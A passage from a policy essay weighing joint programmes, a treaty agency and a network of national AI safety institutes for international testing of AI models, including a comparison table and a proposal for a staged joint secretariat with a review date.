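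The plan has a gap between its two stages. If companies largely police themselves until a global agreement exists, nobody independent will check their claims until then, even though independent checking is one of Burnham's own aims. A joint programme or a stronger network could do some of that checking without waiting for the agreement.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) recommends that Britain also help other middle powers work together. They could make progress without either superpower, at least on common methods and on testing models already on the market. They would find it much harder to get access to unreleased American models against Washington's wishes, as Britain's institute discovered in 2026.

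### The three designs compared

| | Joint programme | New treaty agency | Network of national institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | From about a year to several years | Usually years, faster in a crisis | Already at work |
| Legal power | None over companies | Whatever states grant, possibly including inspection | Only what each member's own government grants |
| Technical skill | Little at first, but it can borrow experts | Little at first, but it can hire if states fund it | Strong in a few members |
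| Membership | Any state in a parent organisation, if the rules allow | States that ratify the treaty | Ten founding members, without China |
| Accountability | To its own board and its parents' boards | To its member states | Each institute to its own government |

The best choice depends on the problem that governments most want to solve. If they want to force a company to admit inspectors, they need national law and perhaps a treaty. If they want to know whether next month's model can plan a cyberattack, the network's stronger institutes are the only realistic choice. A joint programme is the better choice when more than a hundred countries without their own institute want results they can trust and a say in what the evaluators look for.

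International bodies with more legal power tend to attract fewer members. Countries with AI laboratories may refuse to join a treaty that gives inspectors a right to enter them. A programme open to almost every state can attract more members because it requires less of them. Cihon and colleagues identified this trade-off in general terms, and the American position makes it especially severe for AI.

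Accountability is the main weakness of a network of national institutes. Britain's parliament can question the head of Britain's institute, but if a joint test misses a danger in Ghana, a Ghanaian minister has nobody to question. A treaty agency would have a single chain of command. A joint programme falls between the two, because Ghana's delegates could complain to the programme's board, but the parent organisations might blame each other.

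### A joint secretariat over national testers

A mixed design could use each institution for what it does best. For example, the UN and the OECD could set up a small joint secretariat to direct tests by national institutes. The UN would contribute its broad mandate and the OECD its data on AI incidents. The United States and China could both take part.

The secretariat would maintain the tests, accredit institutes and assign two to each model. It would be responsible for faults in the tests, and each institute would be responsible for its own errors in running them.

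LaForge and Orr suggest that governments pool money for research institutions, share testing facilities and set up common systems for reporting incidents. The secretariat could manage these for countries that cannot afford their own. This would extend the benefits beyond the institutes that already have access, although the countries providing the best testers would still have the most influence.

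Governments could build this in stages, each of which would have some value even if the next one failed. In 2027 the institutes could agree on methods for testing AI agents and repeat one another's results. The parent organisations could then approve the secretariat. A declaration at the Manchester summit could commit G20 members to require evaluations, with a FATF-style review of whether they had done so. States that later wanted inspections could negotiate a treaty, using several years of evidence about which tests were useful and where developers had refused access.

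A temporary arrangement risks becoming permanent because it is just good enough. When the International Trade Organization failed, governments relied instead on the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which they applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The agreement did much to lower tariffs, so a long provisional period need not be a disaster. But a secretariat that depended on voluntary access for 47 years would be a poor safeguard against dangerous models.

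Founders could reduce this danger by setting a date for review, perhaps three years after the first evaluation, and agreeing in advance on what would count as failure. They could, for example, commit to opening treaty negotiations if developers or their governments refused access to more than a quarter of the models the secretariat asked to test. This commitment would not bind a future government, but it would make it harder for a government to claim that voluntary testing was working when evaluators had not been able to see the models.
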